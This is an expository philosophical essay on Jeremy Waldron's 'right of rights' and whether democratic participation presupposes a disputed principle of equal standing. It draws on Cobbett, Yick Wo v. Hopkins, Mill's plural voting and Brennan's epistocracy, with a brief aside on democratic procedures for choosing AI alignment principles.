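# Participation as the "Right of Rights", and Whether It Presupposes Equal Standing

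## The dispute in outline

The "right of rights" is the right to take part in making the laws one must obey. The name comes from William Cobbett, an English radical journalist of the early nineteenth century, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron revived it in the 1990s. Waldron was writing about societies in which nearly everyone believes in individual rights but people disagree about what those rights are. He argues that the holders of rights in such a society should settle their disagreements themselves, by taking part as equals in a common decision. Critics reply that taking part "as equals" already relies on a moral principle, that people dispute this principle as they dispute others, and that anyone who appeals to participation has therefore taken a side in the disagreement.

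Most of this debate took place in constitutional theory, where the practical issue was whether courts should have the power to strike down statutes they find contrary to rights. The philosophical issue does not depend on courts and can be introduced with a case that does not involve one.

### A vote on religious freedom

In *Participation*, Waldron (1998) asks readers to suppose that a majority of citizens vote for some limit on the free exercise of religion. Suppose, for example, that the new law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, with no exception for a religious minority whose rules of slaughter forbid stunning. Sixty per cent of the citizens vote for it. The minority protests that the vote has violated its right to religious freedom.

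Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, thinks that most real disputes of this kind are between people who all care about rights. Many in the majority may value religious freedom and believe that it protects belief and worship without exempting anyone from a general law about the treatment of animals. One of Waldron's own examples of a question that divides sincere supporters of rights is whether free exercise requires exemptions from general laws. Such people also disagree about the core of a right, not only about its edges. Two people who disagree about banning racist hate speech, for example, may both think that free speech is the key to the issue and that the case is a central one.

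The vote on slaughter raises two questions: whether religious freedom includes an exemption for the minority, and who should decide whether it does. People can agree on one and disagree on the other. Waldron gives the example of a child misbehaving on a bus. A passenger may think the parent should decide whether to discipline the child, while having no opinion on whether the child deserves it, and may even suspect that a stranger would judge better. Similarly, a citizen who voted against the slaughter law can believe that the law is unjust but that the vote should stand. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox in the theory of democracy, since the citizen seems to think that the law both ought and ought not to be enacted. Waldron answers that the same paradox arises in every political theory that covers both what ought to be done and who decides when people disagree about it.

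Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reasons that bear on who should decide. Outcome-related reasons are reasons to expect good decisions. For example, judges may think more carefully about minorities than voters do, or voters may know more about the lives a law affects. Process-related reasons apply whatever the decision turns out to be, as when a butcher complains of having had no say in a law that butchers must obey. The right of rights is a process-related reason.

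Waldron points out that the question of who decides can't be avoided by adopting the rule that the majority's decision stands unless it violates rights, because that rule is useless in the cases that call for one. The citizens disagree about whether the slaughter law violates a right, so each side would apply the rule and get its own answer. A procedure has to be able to end the disagreement that made it necessary without starting it again.

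### The circumstances of politics

Waldron calls this predicament the circumstances of politics. The members of a group feel the need for a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, traces the idea to the "circumstances of justice" in David Hume and John Rawls, the conditions without which justice would be unnecessary. If resources were unlimited, for instance, nobody would need rules for sharing them. Waldron similarly claims that politics would be pointless among people who already agreed or had no need to act together.

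Many disagreements do not require a common course of action. People can differ about the meaning of *Hamlet*, or about whether the bread and wine of the Eucharist become the body and blood of Christ, without society having to settle the question. The same would be true if the citizens in the example disagreed only about whether God forbids stunning. But an inspector who visits the slaughterhouse must either fine the butcher or not, and leaving the matter alone gives the minority what it wanted. Conflict can also occur without disagreement. Latham-Gambi observes that two people who both reach for the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks that they ought to have it, or have a right to it.

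Commentators have mostly written about disagreement, but Latham-Gambi argues that the need for common action is more fundamental. This matters a good deal for the present dispute because the critics' case rests on how far disagreement reaches, while Waldron usually replies that people must decide something anyway.

There may still be a truth about rights, and Waldron says explicitly that recognising disagreement has nothing to do with moral relativism. Perhaps one side is right about slaughter, but the other side could still reasonably deny it.

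### Terms

A *procedural* principle concerns how to decide, and a *substantive* principle concerns what a decision should contain or what people are owed. "Every adult has one vote" is procedural; "the state must not force people to choose between their trade and their faith" is substantive. The line can blur, as with freedom of speech, which people are owed but which is also necessary for a vote to be worth anything.

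*Legitimacy* is the property that makes a decision binding, or its enforcement permissible, even for those who think it wrong. In the example, legitimacy would give the dissenting butcher a duty to comply, or give the state permission to fine the butcher for refusing. Estlund (2000) notes in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* that the duty or the permission can exist without the other. Driving through a stop sign on a safe and empty road may be morally harmless, and yet the state may be permitted to punish the driver.

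*Reasonable disagreement* is disagreement that remains when people think competently and in good faith. Citizens who weigh animal suffering against religious liberty and reach different conclusions disagree reasonably. Estlund's counterexamples are a citizen who rejects a proposal because it would give too much power to the fairies, and one who rejects any proposal that would not make him king. Mere difference of opinion, which Estlund calls brute disagreement, is everywhere in politics. Waldron needs more than that, and borrows Rawls's idea that conscientious people will often fail to agree on hard questions even after free discussion. Estlund's standard is stricter, since he counts an objection as reasonable only if it has the moral weight to defeat a claim to authority. Much of the dispute depends on whether every sincere and competent objection has that weight.

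*Equal standing* is the principle that each person counts as one, and no more than one, when a group makes a decision. The butcher has one vote on the slaughter law, and so does a professor of animal physiology. *Basic equality* is the deeper claim that all persons have the same moral worth. It covers the butcher's small children, who have no vote. People usually derive equal standing from basic equality, but the children's case suggests that the derivation needs a further step.

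### The presupposition objection

With these terms in hand, the critics' argument can take the following form.

1. People disagree about which rights they have, and they need a common decision all the same.
2. Supporters of participation propose to settle the disagreement by a fair procedure, such as a vote, instead of by one side's view of rights.
3. A procedure is fair only by some moral standard. For a vote, the standard is equal standing.
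4. People disagree about that standard too.
5. So whoever relies on the vote relies on a disputed moral view, as someone who relied on one view of religious freedom would.
6. So the vote has no better title to settle the dispute than a direct appeal to the correct view of religious freedom.

Steps 3, 4 and 6 differ greatly in strength. The weak claim (step 3) is that every procedure rests on some value. The middle claim (step 4) is that people dispute that value too. The strong claim (step 6) is that a procedure therefore has no more authority to settle disputes than a direct appeal to values.

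Waldron accepts the weak claim. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002), a comment on Waldron's book *Law and Disagreement*, shows this by comparing him with Thomas Hobbes. In Eisgruber's summary, Hobbes argued that people fight destructively over justice and would do better to accept some decision-maker, whoever it might be. Waldron shares this starting point but wants a procedure that shows people *equal respect*, which means treating each of them as a moral agent whose judgement matters as much as anyone's. An absolute monarch could end the quarrel over slaughter by decree, but Waldron would still object that the citizens had no say. Even the Hobbesian argument assumes that peace is valuable, so it will not persuade someone who would rather fight than live under an unjust law.

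The middle claim is more damaging, at least to anyone who recommends majority rule as neutral ground. Eisgruber argues that majority rule is one of several competing conceptions of equal respect, and that almost everybody rejects it. The political theorist Charles Beitz, for example, held that equal respect depends partly on what a decision does to people. On that view, the minority in the example could say that a law closing its butchers' shops fails to respect its members as equals, however fairly the officials counted the votes. Waldron grants much of this in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, which lists disputes over the voting age, electoral law, campaign finance, the basis of representation, and how much concern a majority must show before a minority can reasonably be expected to trust it. Waldron writes that it looks like "disagreement all the way down". Many of these disputes,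 though, are about what equal standing requires. Fewer people deny outright that citizens have it, so the middle claim is easier to establish for particular voting rules than for the principle behind them.

Waldron reports hearing the strong claim from philosophers as a question. If people must take a stand on something disputed anyway, why not take a stand on the substance directly? The legal scholar Cormac Mac Amhlaigh makes a related objection, which Bellamy (2016) sets out in *Turtles all the way down* in order to answer it. According to Mac Amhlaigh, those who prefer legislatures to courts because people disagree about rights must hold that no principle is beyond disagreement, which leaves them no basis for preferring legislatures either.

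Philosophers also press the objection against proposals for artificial intelligence. Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the main challenge in giving AI systems values is to identify principles that people widely accept as fair, not to find the true moral theory. Some writers go on to propose that the people an AI system affects should choose its principles by a democratic procedure. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that such a procedure already contains moral assumptions, such as that the vote should be free and equal, which some of those affected may reasonably reject. The procedure's results are justified only if the procedure is. They call this the bootstrapping problem and present it as a difficulty for supporters of democratic alignment to address, not as a refutation.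 *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes only the weak claim that equal weighting, consensus, random choice and other ways of combining people's views each carry different moral priorities.

### Why the weak claim does not yield the strong one

A direct appeal to religious freedom rests on a value, just as the vote does. If that were a defect, both would share it, and it would not change how they compare. The middle claim adds that the value behind the vote is disputed, but so is the value behind the direct appeal. To conclude that the two are equally good bases for a common decision, a critic needs the further premise that no disputed value is ever a better basis for such a decision than another. The objection includes no argument for that premise.

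The two rules differ in at least one visible way. The majority and the minority will agree on whether the slaughter law stands if the rule is "The law stands if more than half of the voters supported it", but they will disagree if the rule is "The law stands unless it violates religious freedom". Waldron's reply to the philosophers' question builds on the need for a rule of the first kind. People have to design some procedure, so they have to consider what would make it fair, and considerations such as voice and participation arise only because people disagree about substance. People will disagree about fairness too, but that is no reason to drop the subject.

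This reply justifies using some procedure, but not voting in particular. A monarch's decree or a coin toss would also give both sides the same answer, and Estlund thinks a coin toss is as fair to the citizens as a majority vote. To favour voting, a defender must argue for the value behind it. Estlund suggests limiting the middle claim by holding that, although people disagree about every account of legitimacy, at least one account is beyond *reasonable* disagreement. Eisgruber leaves the middle claim unchallenged and argues for self-government regardless. Eisgruber rejects the idea that majority rule is neutral, but still finds "powerfully attractive" Waldron's claim that a people is entitled to govern itself by its own judgements about justice. Eisgruber treats this as a controversial moral claim that its supporters must defend on the merits.

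## What "the right of rights" claims

The phrase "right of rights" can express three claims about participation in lawmaking. One is that participation secures all other rights, so people who lack it do not really have any rights. Another is that participation outweighs other rights when it conflicts with them. The third, which is Waldron's, is that participation is an especially fitting right to exercise when rights-holders disagree about which rights they have, though it weighs no more than other rights.

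The political theorist Hannah Arendt's "right to have rights" is a different right, the right to belong to a political community at all. Stateless refugees lack it, whereas the butcher in the slaughter example already belongs to a community and wants a say in its laws.

### Cobbett's argument

Cobbett addressed the last of the six letters in *Advice to Young Men* to "the citizen". The book came out in parts in 1829 and 1830, when most British men could not vote, usually because they owned too little property.

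The argument starts with a story about the origin of society. At first nobody owned anything, and each person took what strength and skill allowed. People then made a compact to divide the land, protect one another's shares, and obey common laws for doing so. Cobbett held that all men are equal by nature and could only have formed a society for the benefit of the whole. He thought nobody would have given up his natural freedom for laws in which he had no say, so the compact must have reserved to every man a share in making the laws. Where men lack that share, he concluded, someone must have taken it from them.

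Cobbett said he reached this conclusion without going into history. The story works better as a test of what free and equal people could accept than as a historical record.

He also used it to explain why other rights depend on participation. Property, in his view, is what nobody can take from a man without his consent. If others can take his goods through a law he had no part in making, he is only looking after the goods until they want them. Cobbett compared him to a shopkeeper whose rich neighbours may take money from the till whenever they please. He therefore called participation the right "without which there is, in fact, no right", and any man who lacked it "a slave, a real slave".

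Slavery was still legal in Britain's Caribbean colonies at the time, and Cobbett's comparison belittled it. He claimed that private ownership even benefited slaves, because owners have an interest in keeping their property healthy, and he described the slaves of Barbados and Jamaica as "sleek and fat". But the comparison shows that he objected more to dependence on another's will than to hardship. A slave with a generous master may eat well, but only for as long as the master chooses, and Cobbett thought that labourers without a vote likewise kept their wages only for as long as others chose.

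### Whom Cobbett left out

Cobbett wanted to remove the property qualification for voting entirely. He argued that property came from labour, so if the law favoured either, it should favour labour. The state also called on poor men to fight invaders and put down riots, and he could not see how it could treat them as equals for that purpose but not in making the laws. He wanted even paupers, who lived on parish relief, to have the vote. At Ely he had seen three paupers breaking stones on the roads who had all been overseers of the poor within the previous seven years. He thought it unjust to take away a man's vote because he had lost his money.

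He nevertheless excluded four groups, and gave reasons for each:

- Minors, because the law treated them as infants who could not make a compact, and made their parents answer for any damage they did.
- Women, because husbands answered in law for their wives, and because "the very nature of their sex" made voting incompatible with the harmony and happiness of society.
- Men guilty of what he called indelible crimes, because they had broken laws to which they had assented and so had forfeited the right.
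- The insane, because the law demanded no duties of them.

The exclusion of women conflicts with Cobbett's own reasoning. He considered the suggestion that labourers already had a share in the laws "virtually", because their employers voted and would act for them. He replied that if the rich could act for the poor, the head of the nation could equally well act for the rich, and nobody else would need a vote. The same reply applies to husbands who act for their wives. His legal reason also does not cover widows and unmarried women, who had no husbands to answer for them. He gave no argument for his remaining point, about the nature of their sex. Cobbett's idea of natural equality therefore did not settle who counted as an equal.

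### Does participation secure other rights?

One can hold that the vote protects other rights without accepting Cobbett's compact. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), Justice Stanley Matthews described voting as a fundamental political right "because preservative of all rights". In the same sentence, he wrote that the law regarded voting as a privilege that society grants on its own conditions, not strictly as a natural right, whereas Cobbett had derived the right to vote directly from the law of nature.

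The facts of that case count against Cobbett's stronger claim that there are no rights without participation. Yick Wo had run a laundry in San Francisco for twenty-two years. A city ordinance required the board of supervisors' consent for any laundry in a wooden building. The board refused him and about two hundred other Chinese owners but approved all but one of the non-Chinese applicants. Yick Wo was a subject of the Emperor of China and had no vote. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection covered him and ordered his release from jail.

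A defender of Cobbett could answer that other people's votes had put that guarantee into the constitution, and that the supervisors might have treated the laundrymen better if the laundrymen could have voted them out. Both points are plausible, but they support the weaker claim that rights are usually safer when their holders can vote.

Even the weaker claim has limits, as the slaughter law shows. Cobbett's labourers made up a large part of the population, so votes for all of them would have given them real power over Parliament. Votes give a religious minority of three per cent less power. They may win it allies, or concessions from a party that needs a few more seats, but in the example its members voted and lost. The law closed their butchers' shops even though they had a share in making it and so were not slaves by Cobbett's test.

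Participation also depends on other rights. Waldron cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that nobody can meaningfully exercise any right without physical security and enough to live on. Waldron applies this to voting, which means little amid terror or starvation. If being indispensable to other rights made a right the "right of rights", security and subsistence would qualify at least as well as participation.

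### Does participation outweigh other rights?

"Right of rights" has the same form as "king of kings", so it naturally sounds like a ranking. Cobbett encouraged this reading by calling participation "the great right of all". Readers of Waldron often read him the same way. In a 2015 Durham law thesis, Murray describes Waldron as arguing that participation is "the fundamental right". Murray also reports an objection from the legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh, who denies that giving people a say matters more than what is decided.

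This reading is mistaken. In his 1998 article, Waldron asks whether letting stand a vote against a religious practice gives participation more weight than religious freedom. He answers that it is inappropriate to talk of conflict and relative weight in such a case.

The two rights would conflict if, for example, a religious procession on election day blocked the only road to a polling station. The police could not fully protect both the marchers' worship and the residents' votes, so they would have to decide which mattered more. The slaughter law doesn't force that choice, because an exemption for the minority would take away nobody's vote. Citizens who voted to grant an exemption would be exercising the same right to participate as citizens who voted to refuse it, and that right gives nobody a reason to vote either way.

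Ranking the rights would also misdescribe what the citizens think. Anyone who says participation outweighs religious freedom here concedes that the law infringes religious freedom but excuses the infringement. Most of the law's supporters would reject that defence because they believe religious freedom never included an exemption from general laws. The minority would reject it too, because they think the infringement has no excuse.

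### Waldron's claim

According to Waldron, participation is special because its exercise seems "peculiarly appropriate" when reasonable right-holders disagree about their other rights. The right to a jury trial is similar. It does not outweigh an innocent person's right to stay out of prison, but applies when prosecution and defence disagree about whether the accused is innocent and somebody has to decide. Likewise, religious freedom is the subject of the slaughter vote and does not compete with the right to vote on it. Jurors normally have no stake in the verdict, however, while voters are deciding about their own rights. Waldron thinks the voters' stake makes the vote more fitting, because people who are fit to have rights are also fit to think about them.

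A citizen who opposes the slaughter law but accepts the vote relies on two kinds of reason. In *Rights and Majorities*, Waldron (1990) says that one concerns whether a decision is *justified*, meaning right on its merits, and the other whether it is *legitimate*, which he uses there to mean made in the way such decisions ought to be made. Suppose someone in California votes for a lower speed limit because lives matter more than fast cars. That reason concerns justification. If most voters disagree, officials have a reason based on legitimacy to keep the old limit. Neither kind of reason can replace the other. If everyone voted for whatever the majority thought, there would be no opinions to count.

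In the slaughter example, a voter should ask whether religious freedom requires an exemption. The majority's opposition to one does not answer that question, though it may be a good reason for the inspector to enforce the law the next morning. Participation is a reason for the inspector but not for the voter, so it is never weighed against religious freedom.

Under this claim, voters must still respect other people's rights. Waldron takes as his model John Locke, who held that the legislature is the supreme power in a state but that natural rights limit what it may do. Legislators respect those limits by asking, as they deliberate and vote, whether a bill oversteps them. Voters who never considered whether the slaughter law was fair to the minority would not be doing the job Waldron gives them.

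Waldron also limits the claim to disagreement in good faith. He accepts that a majority's decisions lose their legitimacy when it holds a minority in contempt, but adds that in such a society no court or monarch could decide legitimately either. This limit excludes cases like the San Francisco ordinance, which looked like a fire precaution, but the U.S. Supreme Court found no reason for the way the supervisors applied it except hostility to the owners' race and nationality. If the citizens in the example passed the slaughter law to drive the minority out of town, and talked about animal suffering only as a cover, Waldron's claim would not support the law. People may well disagree about whether a particular law was passed in good faith.

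A right can matter in this way without ranking first. Peter (2013), in *The Human Right to Political Participation*, argues that participation is a basic human right because legitimacy requires it. This supports including participation among the basic rights but leaves open how much weight it has against the others.

### Priority in practice

The minority's butcher may find this too subtle, since the inspector will fine him whether or not the law violates his religious freedom. If the vote ever conflicts with the right, the vote will prevail, and he may say that this is all anyone means by priority.

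Waldron answers that having the authority to decide is different from being correct. Murray quotes him as writing in *Law and Disagreement* that the political process cannot affect the truth about what rights people have. It settles only which view the society will act on. Estlund adds that Waldron does not base the authority of majorities on any tendency to be right. Losing the vote therefore gives the butcher no reason to conclude that he was wrong about religious freedom.

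Being correct does not give someone authority either. Waldron imagines that British politicians cannot agree on how to reform elections, and the Queen loses patience and announces a new voting system. Even if she picks the most democratic system, she has taken a decision that belonged to the people or their representatives. New Zealand settled a similar question in two referendums, and Waldron thinks its citizens would have had something to be glad of even if they had chosen badly, because the mistake would have been their own.

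Every final decision-maker has the kind of priority the butcher complains of. If a court could strike down the slaughter law, its ruling would stand even if it was mistaken, and the losing side could say that the judges' power had come before its rights. Matthews observed in *Yick Wo* that the authority to make final decisions must always lie somewhere. Waldron points out that Supreme Court justices disagree about rights as much as anyone and settle the matter by majority vote, sometimes five to four. Yet few people conclude from this that Americans value a judge's vote more than freedom of religion.

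The difference between authority and rank also affects what the butcher can say after the vote. If participation had outweighed his right, he would have no complaint left. On Waldron's account, he can still say that the law violates his religious freedom and ask his fellow citizens to repeal it for that reason. They would repeal it by exercising the same right of participation that they exercised in passing it.

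Murray raises a difficulty about the word "correct", finding two of Waldron's statements incompatible. In one article Waldron wrote that, from a God's-eye view, one side in a dispute about rights is no doubt right and the other wrong. In another he counted himself an anti-realist, someone who denies that there are moral facts for people to be right about. The distinction between authority and correctness can hold on either view. It requires only that a vote does not make a law just. An anti-realist can accept that, and can condemn the slaughter law in the same terms before and after the vote.

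The harm to the butcher remains. Waldron admits that a wrong decision about rights violates them, and he calls it "honourable" to choose procedures for their ability to avoid such decisions. His critics think this concession should decide the matter. The philosopher Cécile Fabre, whom Murray discusses, grants that any settlement is better than none but denies that this makes every settlement acceptable. She asks why the view of people who are wrong about rights should prevail. The legal theorist Larry Alexander adds that respecting a mistaken moral judgement may mean letting those who hold it impose immoral constraints on others. The butcher could also object that the citizens could have left the decision to someone more likely to get it right.

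Waldron replies that the citizens have no agreed way to tell who that is, because each side would judge a court's reliability by its own view of the exemption. Murray argues that this reply will not persuade anyone who believes in moral truth, because they can say that one side's standard is the right one. That may be so, but the other side will say the same about its own standard.

Waldron still needs a reason to recommend a vote over a court, and that reason cannot depend on who is right about slaughter. He looks for one in the idea of a person who has rights.

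## From holding rights to having an equal say

Waldron thinks that people who believe in individual rights already hold a belief that commits them to letting right-holders vote on what those rights are. He made the argument in a 1993 article, *A Right-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights*, and again in the opening paragraphs of *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*.

In the later version, Waldron writes that we show "a measure of confidence" in people's moral capacities when we recognise them as having rights. He means above all the ability to think responsibly about how one's own interests relate to other people's. When the butcher's neighbours recognise his right to practise his religion, they trust him to use it with some regard for them, without asking him to prove beforehand that he will. A voter needs the same ability to judge whether the slaughter law is fair. Waldron concludes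 that confidence in ordinary people as right-holders is the same conviction as confidence in them as voters.

Waldron's 1993 article, as summarised and quoted in a reader's online notes from 2021, argues that when a person tries to put a right beyond her fellow citizens' reach by writing it into a constitution, her attitude towards them is "a combination of self-assurance and mistrust". She is sure of her own formulation, and she expects any alternative that elected legislators might adopt to be so misguided or ill-motivated that they should not have the chance. Waldron thinks this mistrust fits badly with a belief in rights, which credits people with the ability to think and choose for themselves.

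Waldron rejects the argument that a society can limit its own future decisions without mistrusting anybody else, as a drinker does when he tells his friends not to give back his car keys, whatever he says later. He argues that the drinker is one person who knows his own weakness, while the citizens of a society are many people who disagree in good faith. Later generations also never agreed to the limits.

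Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To recognise that people have rights is to trust their capacity to weigh their own interests against other people's.
2. That capacity is what people need in order to take part in making laws.
3. So whoever recognises people's rights already accepts that they are fit to take part.
4. To refuse a say to people whose fitness one accepts is to insult them.
5. So people who have rights should have a say in making the laws, and an equal say.

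The last four words do not follow from anything before them. The earlier steps concern whether a person should have a say at all, and a man with one vote still has a say even if his neighbour has three. Waldron's chapter first uses the phrase "on equal terms" after the passage on moral capacities, when describing what democracy requires. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a premise about equality that the appeal to capacities does not supply.

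### Rights without capacities

A baby has a right to food and a right not to be hurt, and people can recognise these rights without believing that she can weigh her interests against someone else's. So unless babies have no rights, the argument's opening premise, that recognising a person's rights involves trusting their moral capacities, is too broad.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of rights easily accommodates babies. On his view, a person has a right when one of their interests is "sufficient ground for holding another to be subject to a duty". A baby's interest in eating is enough to give her parents a duty to feed her, even if she can't claim or understand the right. Waldron himself, in *Rights and human rights*, calls Raz's account a useful starting point because it is the most comprehensive, though he adds that other theorists emphasise personhood and respect instead of interests.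 Children were already a known difficulty for theories of rights by 1976, when the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick described children's rights as a test case for such theories in the title of an article, which Nino (1992) reprinted in the collection *Rights*.

*Why Respect for Freedom Cannot Explain the Content and Grounds* suggests how theorists come to overlook children. If they picture a political community as rational agents making agreements, they will see the typical right-holder as a rational, self-determining adult and anyone else as an aberration. Cobbett pictured society this way when he excluded minors for being unable to make a compact.

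Waldron can narrow the premise to rights that leave a decision to their holders, such as what to believe or whom to marry, and exclude rights that mainly protect them, such as the right to food. It would be odd to let the butcher decide what God requires of him while thinking him incapable of moral thought. The baby is then no longer a counterexample, since she will acquire these decision-making rights at roughly the same stage of life as the vote. Waldron's own wording varies on how many rights the premise covers. Early in the chapter he says that "many" rights rest on respect for moral agency, but a little later he says that all rights require the same sort of respect for individuals as democracy does.

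Waldron says that he used the connection between rights and democracy "to embarrass theorists of rights" who were indifferent to democratic decisions, but the argument works against fewer of them if its premise is narrowed. A theorist who thinks that every right protects an interest can say that the butcher has a strong interest in living by his conscience, and then ask which institution would protect that interest best. If the answer is a court, the theorist can accept it without contradicting his beliefs about rights.

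Running one's own life also differs from making laws for other people, as Waldron acknowledges when he says that voting is not just a matter of freedom. A vote is what lawyers, following the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, call a *power*, an ability to change what other people may or must do in law. One vote seldom does this alone, but together with enough others it can force a butcher to close his shop. Parents may let a girl of fifteen decide whether to keep attending worship without thinking that she should help decide how the whole country may worship. So even someone who fully trusts people with rights over their own lives might want more evidence before trusting them with power over others. Waldron would presumably reply that using a right responsibly already involves thinking about other people. That is true, but it shows only that both tasks call on the same ability, and making laws could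 still demand more of it.

### Differences of degree

People also differ in how well they reason about right and wrong. If standing depended on moral capacity, it would seem that citizens with more of it should have higher standing. Waldron answers this objection with an idea from Rawls, the *range property*.

A range property is a yes-or-no property that something has because a variable quantity falls within a certain range. Rawls illustrated the idea with the points inside a circle, which lie at different distances from the centre but are all equally inside. If basic equality rests on a range property, then the butcher and the professor of physiology can be equals even though one of them reasons better.

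In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Waldron argues that equality rests on several capacities, including reason, personal autonomy, moral thought and action, and love, and not on any single characteristic. He treats each capacity as a range property. Differences in degree still matter for other purposes. For example, a university may appoint the better physiologist without denying that the other candidates are her equals as persons. Waldron calls this shifting of attention between people's shared status and their differences in degree "scintillation".

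The circle analogy does not settle how wide the range should be. An aristocrat could define a range of noble birth and say that everybody inside it is equally noble. Waldron therefore needs a reason to think that the wide range matters more than the narrower ones within it. A plausible reason is that anyone who passes the minimum can understand a moral demand, reply to it, and take the blame for ignoring it, and that gaining this ability changes a person's moral position more than any later improvement does. Criminal law similarly holds a slow-witted thief and a brilliant one to the same statute, provided that both knew what they were doing.

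Some human beings never reach the minimum. As a review in Commonweal points out, Waldron acknowledges that his argument makes it difficult to grant equality to the profoundly disabled. This is a serious problem for an account of basic equality, which is meant to cover everyone, but less serious for an account of voting, since most people already accept that small children have equal worth and no vote. But then the range that gives people equal worth can't be the same as the range that gives them a say. A defender of equal standing has to explain where the range for having a say begins, and why variation above that point shouldn't affect a person's share of political power.

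### Hitler and Schweitzer

Some philosophers deny that people have equal worth. Steinhoff (2019), in *Waldron on the “Basic Equality” of Hitler and Schweitzer*, imagines that Adolf Hitler and the philanthropist and doctor Albert Schweitzer are in the sea next to your lifeboat, and you can save only one. You know that Hitler will never hurt anyone again, although he has not repented. Steinhoff thinks that a believer in basic equality would have to toss a coin, and that nearly everyone else would rightly find this silly.

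Waldron had already replied to an earlier statement of this example, saying that other moral principles allow us to treat the two men differently, for instance by denouncing Hitler, punishing him, or using force to stop him. He also argued that we need basic equality to limit what people do to terrorists and mass murderers, as a reminder that even they are human. Steinhoff answers that letting Hitler drown would not punish him unless the rescuer meant it as a punishment. If you saved Schweitzer instead of a cat, nobody would infer that you were punishing the cat. Steinhoff also considers prevention irrelevant, since the example rules out further harm. He argues that limits don't require equality, because something of lesser worth still has worth, as a ten-dollar bill does beside a hundred-dollar bill. People can condemn the torture of cats without believing that cats are their equals, and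 they can likewise refuse to torture Hitler.

Steinhoff also considers whether Hitler might have forfeited his right to life while his life kept its value. That would explain why the rescuer chooses Schweitzer even if the two lives have equal worth. To rule out this explanation, Steinhoff supposes that Schweitzer has waived his own right to life in such emergencies and told the rescuer to toss a coin if the rescuer's conscience requires it. Neither man then has a right to life in this emergency, yet the case for saving Schweitzer seems even stronger.

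Steinhoff is right that punishment and prevention do not explain the choice, but his conclusion that only unequal worth can explain it is less secure. He calls the generous Schweitzer of the last version "particularly worthy of being saved", which sounds like a judgement about merit, and he separates merit from moral worth at the start of the paper. One could think both that Schweitzer's actions earned him the place in the boat and that the two men had equal worth as persons throughout.

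Even if Steinhoff is right, his example has little bearing on the slaughter vote. It concerns a man who organised genocide, and gives no reason to think that the professor is worth more than the butcher. At most it might support taking the vote away from people guilty of terrible crimes, as Cobbett wanted. Someone can reject basic equality in extreme cases and still support equal votes for almost everybody. Writers who do not dispute equal worth pose a greater threat to equal votes.

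### Equal worth and unequal votes

A right to political participation need not include a right to an equal say. Peter argues that the human right to participate need not amount to a right to democracy, and defends a weaker requirement. *Is There a Human Right to Democracy* warns instead that treating democracy as a human right "threatens to strip away its demanding substance". Equality is a large part of what makes democracy demanding.

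John Stuart Mill thought that nearly all adults, women included, should have a vote and that some should have more than one. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that when two people with a joint interest in some business disagree about it, the wiser or better of the two "has a claim to superior weight", a line Estlund (2007) uses as the epigraph to the first chapter of *Democratic Authority*. Mill saw that it was difficult to find out who was wiser. He proposed to go by occupation, giving a foreman more votes than a labourer and a member of a learned profession more than either, and to add examinations that anyone could take, however poor. He refused to give extra votes for wealth as such, and he insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to pass laws in the interest of their own class.

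In reply to the charge of insult, Mill agreed that people with no vote have a right to feel insulted, because the law treats them as nobodies. But he thought only a fool would take offence at the idea that somebody else's opinion deserved more weight than his own. If Mill is right, giving the professor two extra votes doesn't insult the butcher, as long as the butcher has a vote too.

As a utilitarian, Mill held that an equal amount of happiness counts equally, whoever enjoys it, so he did not think a professor's happiness mattered more than a butcher's. If extra votes for the educated lead to better laws for everyone, a person can support them *because* everyone's interests count the same. Basic equality, understood as equal concern for people's interests, therefore does not imply equal votes. It might if unequal votes always led to neglect of those who had fewer, but that is a claim about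 politics that would need evidence.

The slaughter law shows how hard it is to apply Mill's scheme. The professor knows more than the butcher about how much an animal feels during slaughter. But she may know nothing about having to choose between one's trade and one's faith, and her training doesn't make her a better judge of whether religious freedom includes exemptions from general laws. A rule that gave her three votes would count her opinion three times on these matters as well as on the animal's pain. Mill could answer that education improves judgement in general. Perhaps it does, but the minority would want better evidence of this than a diploma.

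The political philosopher Jason Brennan went further in *Against Democracy* (2016), which defends *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. Brennan starts from the rights of people affected by a decision. A defendant has a complaint if jurors convict him without looking at the evidence, even if the verdict happens to be right. Voters also make high-stakes decisions for people who did not agree to them, and Brennan thinks those people have a right to have the decisions made competently and in good faith. He discusses several ways to secure this, including an examination for voters, extra votes for those who pass it, and a body of knowledgeable citizens with a veto over legislation. Brennan argues that nobody's worth gives them authority over others, not that the ignorant are worth less.

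Brennan's argument is awkward for Waldron because it also starts from rights. Waldron thinks people who are fit to have rights are owed a vote, whereas Brennan treats a vote as a power that other right-holders may ask the voter to justify. The butcher in the example might prefer that voters had to learn what stunning involves and what his religion forbids before they voted on his livelihood.

Brennan's jury comparison weakens where people disagree about what competence is. An examiner can test whether voters know how stunning works, but she can't test whether they understand religious freedom without deciding the point in dispute. Whoever writes the exam would therefore gain some of the power it takes from those who fail. If Brennan limits the exam to uncontroversial facts, it is less clear that those who pass will make better moral decisions. Critics also object that those who pass would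 tend to be richer and better educated than the population as a whole, and would overlook everyone else's interests. Brennan replies that most voters do not vote out of self-interest, and that poorly informed people cannot reliably use their votes to help themselves. How far the objection holds depends on evidence about particular electorates.

### Arneson's mountain

The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that people have a basic right to an equal say of any kind. The handout *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* sets out a version of his argument from 2004. People have an equal say, in Arneson's sense, if any two of them with the same talents and the same willingness to spend resources on politics would have the same chance of influencing the outcome. A right to an equal say would be *basic* if people had it by nature, whether or not it did any good. Arneson holds that a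 right to significant power over other people's lives can be justified only by its results. A right to an equal say gives its holders such power, so it can't be basic.

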